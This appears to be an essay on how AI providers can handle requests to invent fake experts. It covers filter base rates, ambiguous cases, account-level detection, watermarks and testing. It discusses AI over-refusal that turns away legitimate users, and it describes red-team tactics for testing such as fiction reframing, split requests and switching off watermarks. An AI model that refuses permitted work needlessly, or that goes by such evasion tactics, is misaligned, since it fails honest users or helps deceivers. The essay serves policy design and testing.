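In *EduGuardBench*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they gave 14 models the role of a teacher and tried to persuade them to help with cheating and other misconduct. The models that complied least often were also the most likely to explain the real-world risk or the principle at stake when they refused. Better training could produce both, so this does not show that explaining made the models safer.

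OpenAI's safe-completion training offers a way to choose between these answers. The method, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiplies the scores, so a dangerous answer gets zero however helpful it is. A refusal can get some credit if it offers a good alternative. In a controlled comparison on 2,000 requests, human reviewers found the model trained this way more helpful 53% of the time and the model trained to refuse more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse.

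The same paper treats an answer about wrongdoing as unsafe if it would make harm materially easier. That would rule out answering customers as the cardiologist, but probably not giving her a name. If the user states a harmful plan, the model should decline even a request it could otherwise answer.

### Cues and how they mislead

Most users don't state a plan, so a model has to rely on cues. All of the useful ones also appear in honest requests.

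| Cue | Why it suggests deception | Who else sends it |
|---|---|---|
| A named live outlet | Real readers will see the text | A press officer drafting for a real expert, or a novelist setting a scene |
| A licence number in a real format | Somebody may check it or rely on it | A props department, a software tester, or a practitioner giving her own number |
| Instructions to hide the text's origin | The user expects readers to object to the origin | A dissident, someone writing in a second language, or anyone who dislikes chatbot prose |
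| Many personas at once | A fake consensus needs a crowd | A game studio or a course designer |
| Health or money at stake | A false belief could do serious harm | A nurse trainer, a television writer, or a real clinic |

Inventing licence numbers is risky even when the user is honest. The Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC) regulates dietitians, paramedics and several other professions in Britain. Its *Help with checking the Register to find a professional* explains that registration numbers consist of a profession's code letters and up to six digits. A number that a chatbot invents in this format may belong to a real dietitian. A model should therefore avoid realistic numbers even in a script, where an impossible one would usually work just as well.

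High stakes indicate how much harm a deception could do, but not whether the user intends one. A model that treats every medical request as suspicious will turn away nurses. If it is less careful whenever the subject is low-stakes, such as mattresses, it will help create fake experts like many of those Press Gazette found in British newspapers.

Counting the cues can also mislead. A nurse trainer who wants twenty clinicians with realistic registration numbers triggers three of them. The operators behind Manuel Godsin, the invented academic, needed only one persona, and a careful deceiver can write a request that contains none of the cues in the table.

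### Why a good filter flags mostly honest people

Suppose a provider receives 100,000 requests for personas, of which 2% are deceptive. Its filter catches 90% of the deceptive requests and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These figures are invented for illustration.

The filter stops 2,000 × 0.9 = 1,800 deceptive requests. It also blocks 98,000 × 0.05 = 4,900 legitimate ones, so nearly three-quarters of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong. In general, the share of flagged requests that are deceptive is

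p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of all requests that are deceptive, t is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags. When p is small, even a low f produces more false alarms than real ones.

Now suppose the provider applies the filter only to 1,000 requests with strong cues, such as a live product page together with a licence number, and 40% of these are deceptive.

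| | All persona requests | Requests with strong cues |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Deceptive requests | 2,000 | 400 |
| Deceptive requests blocked | 1,800 | 360 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 4,900 | 30 |
| Share of blocked requests that are deceptive | 27% | 92% |

The provider now misses 1,640 of the 2,000 deceptive requests if the 1,000 requests in the second column are among the original 100,000, even though that column looks far better. The column probably also overstates the filter's accuracy, because the filter is likely to rely on the same cues that put these requests in the group. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the legitimate requests there, it would block 180 of them, and the share of blocked requests that were deceptive would fall to 67%.

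A provider could use the filter on both groups and respond differently to each. When the filter flags a request without strong cues, the model could ask a question or add a label, which would delay most of the 4,900 legitimate users by a few seconds. Most outright refusals would then be of requests with strong cues. Even there, blocking 360 requests would stop fewer than 360 deceivers, because some would go to another chatbot.

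### Five ambiguous requests

A request to "write an About page for our in-house nutritionist" probably comes from a business that has one. The model should write the page, leave gaps for the nutritionist's name and training, and ask the owner to fill them in. It should not make up a plausible degree, because the owner might publish it without noticing. If the business turns out not to have a nutritionist, the model could offer to write a page about whoever develops the recipes. It could also give the owner a practical reason not to invent one, since Press Gazette reports that Google changed its guidelines in 2025 to penalise websites with made-up author profiles.

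The owner asked for a finished page, and a complete example would show her what a good one looks like. The model can write one with an obviously fake name and degree.

Suppose a user writes, "Write three testimonials from dermatologists for our skincare site. We launch on Friday." Dermatologists may have tested the cream, but the user has passed on nothing they said, so the model should not write the praise. It could instead supply a template with blanks for what each dermatologist observed and over how long, along with an email inviting real dermatologists to comment.

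The template helps a dishonest seller a little with the layout, but the seller would still have to invent the findings, which are the part that would deceive customers. A stricter reader would refuse altogether, arguing that the launch date shows the text will be published and that any template makes a fake easier to produce, but refusing would deprive an honest seller of the email.

Suppose a user writes, "A journalist needs a sleep expert's comment by four. Write it and make it sound human." The user is asking the model to hide the text's origin from a real journalist, but the request could be legitimate, because PR officers routinely draft comments for real clients to approve. The model could ask who the expert is and offer a draft for the expert to check.

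The best objection to asking for the expert's name is that it won't stop liars, who will supply a name the model can't verify, and it will delay honest PR officers working to a deadline. The objection is probably right for a comment about pillows, which the model could write with a blank for the expert's name. But a comment about chest pain would justify the delay.

*"Generate 30 doctors with specialities and registration numbers to test our hospital booking system"* is probably the most innocent of the five requests, even though it has several cues. The model should provide all 30 doctors, with registration numbers that have the right length but an impossible prefix.

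A software tester might reply that those numbers are useless for testing because the system will reject them. The hospital could relax the check in its test version, but that is extra work for a problem the tester did not create. Medical regulators could help by reserving some registration numbers, as Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, does with telephone numbers for use in television and radio drama.

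A blogger who writes about money under a pen name might ask a model for a biography that includes ten years at an investment bank. The pen name is fine, but the job is acceptable only if she held it. If she did, "spent ten years in banking" is true and doesn't identify her. If she didn't, the model could write a biography that discloses the pen name and describes experience she does have, such as paying off her own debts.

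If a blogger says she worked at a bank, readers who move their pensions on her advice would be relying on that claim. Some people would find a chatbot that questions bloggers about their careers insufferable, and would say nobody relies much on a free blog. They have a point if she writes about packing cheaper lunches.

### What one conversation cannot show

The 2025 Model Spec acknowledges that OpenAI cannot address every risk through the model's behaviour alone. For example, ChatGPT drops part of the text when a conversation gets too long, so the model may not see an earlier message in which somebody mentioned a supplement shop.

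The provider can look at the whole account instead. Suppose it runs the filter described above on forty persona requests from each account and investigates any account with at least ten flags. A deceptive account would collect 36 flags on average and an honest one two. If the filter's mistakes were independent, about one honest account in 50,000 would reach ten. In practice they would not be, because someone writing a hospital saga would set off the filter repeatedly for the same reason. A person should therefore review the account before closing it and check, for example, whether the biographies link to a shop.

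Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed 52,000 appeals and won 1,700, about 3% of appeals and 0.1% of bans. The true rate of mistaken bans could be well above 0.1%, since many people who lose an account unfairly will not appeal. The figures cover violations of every kind and do not show how many bans involved invented experts.

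By sharing information, companies can connect parts of an invented expert that were made with different tools, as when OpenAI's information led Meta to the Burke Institute's personas. Names are of little use for this because they are easy to replace. A shop's web address or a commission code is harder to change and more likely to lead to whoever is being paid. But sharing also spreads mistakes. If several companies had acted on Press Gazette's suspicion of Jessica Leoni, the relationships expert, they might not all have learned that Press Gazette later withdrew it.

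Provenance marks are another way to pass information on. Some tools attach a signed record of how an image was made to its file, and others hide a watermark in the picture or sound. A screenshot usually lacks the signed record, and people who run open-weight models can often switch watermarking off. Text watermarks work by slightly favouring some words over others, so a three-sentence biography may be too short for a detector to find one reliably.

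Even a perfect mark would show only that a tool made the picture. The Mayo Clinic's disclosed replica of a real surgeon would carry the same mark as an invented cardiologist's portrait, while a stock photograph of an actor in a white coat would carry none. Finding a mark gives an editor good reason to check the expert, but editors should check even when there is no mark.

### What publishers can check

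NHS Employers' *Professional registration and qualification checks standard* requires employers such as hospitals to routinely check the registration of every healthcare professional. Newspapers have no such duty, although searching a public register takes only a minute or two.

Anyone can search the HCPC register by profession and surname, but HCPC warns that this can return more than one person, and an impostor can use the name of someone who is registered. After finding a name, the journalist therefore also needs to reach the registered person through a route the sender did not supply, such as the switchboard at that person's hospital.

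Journalists have tried other checks. Rosie Taylor, a freelance journalist, told Press Gazette in 2025 that she had received three near-identical replies to one request at the same moment, all with the same headshot. She now accepts emailed comments only from people she knows and trusts or can verify by phone. Another outlet asked a PR agency's client to confirm a comment by emailing the outlet directly.

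These checks expose lazy fakes, but anyone can open an email account, and voice models now handle calls. Speaking to a real person doesn't prove who they are either. The Telegraph withdrew an interview about school fees after learning that the supposed banker had lied about his identity. An online profile is even weaker evidence. Emma-Elizabeth Byrne, who gave a conference talk on how to create fake authors, told Press Gazette that marketers now build LinkedIn pages for them and that the best are almost undetectable.

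Journalists can also check who sent the comment. Press Gazette reports that two British PR bodies have pointed journalists to public directories of their members, but membership is voluntary, so a missing name means little. Journalists can also consult Press Gazette's list of suspect experts and brands. Waugh describes it as a live document, so the paper can at least remove mistakes.

No statutory register covers sleep consultants or interior designers, who make up a large share of the experts in Press Gazette's investigations. An editor quoting one has to find an employer or past client who knows the person, or leave the title out. Patients can do some checking themselves, and in 2026 the Professional Standards Authority ran a campaign urging people to look for its quality mark before booking a practitioner. Few people will do this for every doctor they scroll past, so a check by the publisher,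 which protects all its readers, is worth much more.

### How to test a policy

A provider needs to know how often its policy lets a deception through and how often it turns away a legitimate user. It should report these two rates separately. If only 2% of requests are deceptive, a model that helps everybody handles 98% of requests correctly but stops none of the deceptive ones.

The test could request the same invented cardiologist for a novel, for a live product page and with no stated purpose. Uppaal and colleagues use matched sets like this and count a set as safe only if the model answers all three versions safely, so good results on easy requests can't offset bad ones elsewhere. The test should also require real help with the novel, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything. It should word the ambiguous request in several ways, as theirs does.

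The ambiguous version has no single correct answer, but assessors could still judge a response by whether customers would believe it if a seller published it unchanged, and whether a web designer could use it without starting again. A labelled template would do well on both.

Automated grading needs particular care here. When Uppaal and colleagues compared their grader with human judges on ambiguous requests, its harm scores were off by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3 and seem to have been mostly too low. Jiang and colleagues sensibly tested several models as graders on 200 responses that people had already labelled, then used the one that agreed best with those labels.

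The test should also continue after the model's first answer. If the model asks where the text will appear, some simulated users should answer honestly and others should lie. If it refuses, some should present the request as fiction or ask for the name, biography and testimonial in separate messages. The provider should run the whole test through the programming interface as well as the app.

The provider also needs to test enough requests. If a model refuses none of n legitimate requests, its true rate of false refusal could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 legitimate requests with no refusals, and a provider that wants separate figures for novelists and nurse trainers needs about 300 requests from each group.

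Missed deceptions are harder to count once the policy is in use, because nobody has flagged them. In the example with 100,000 requests, the filter passes 93,300, of which only 200 are deceptive. Reviewers who read 1,000 of the passed requests at random would find about two deceptive ones, if they recognised them. A provider could measure misses more efficiently by planting accounts. It could hire people to build fake cardiologists over several weeks, without telling the investigators which accounts were theirs, and count how many the investigators found and how long it took. It could also hire novelists and course designers to work the same way, and count how many lost their accounts.
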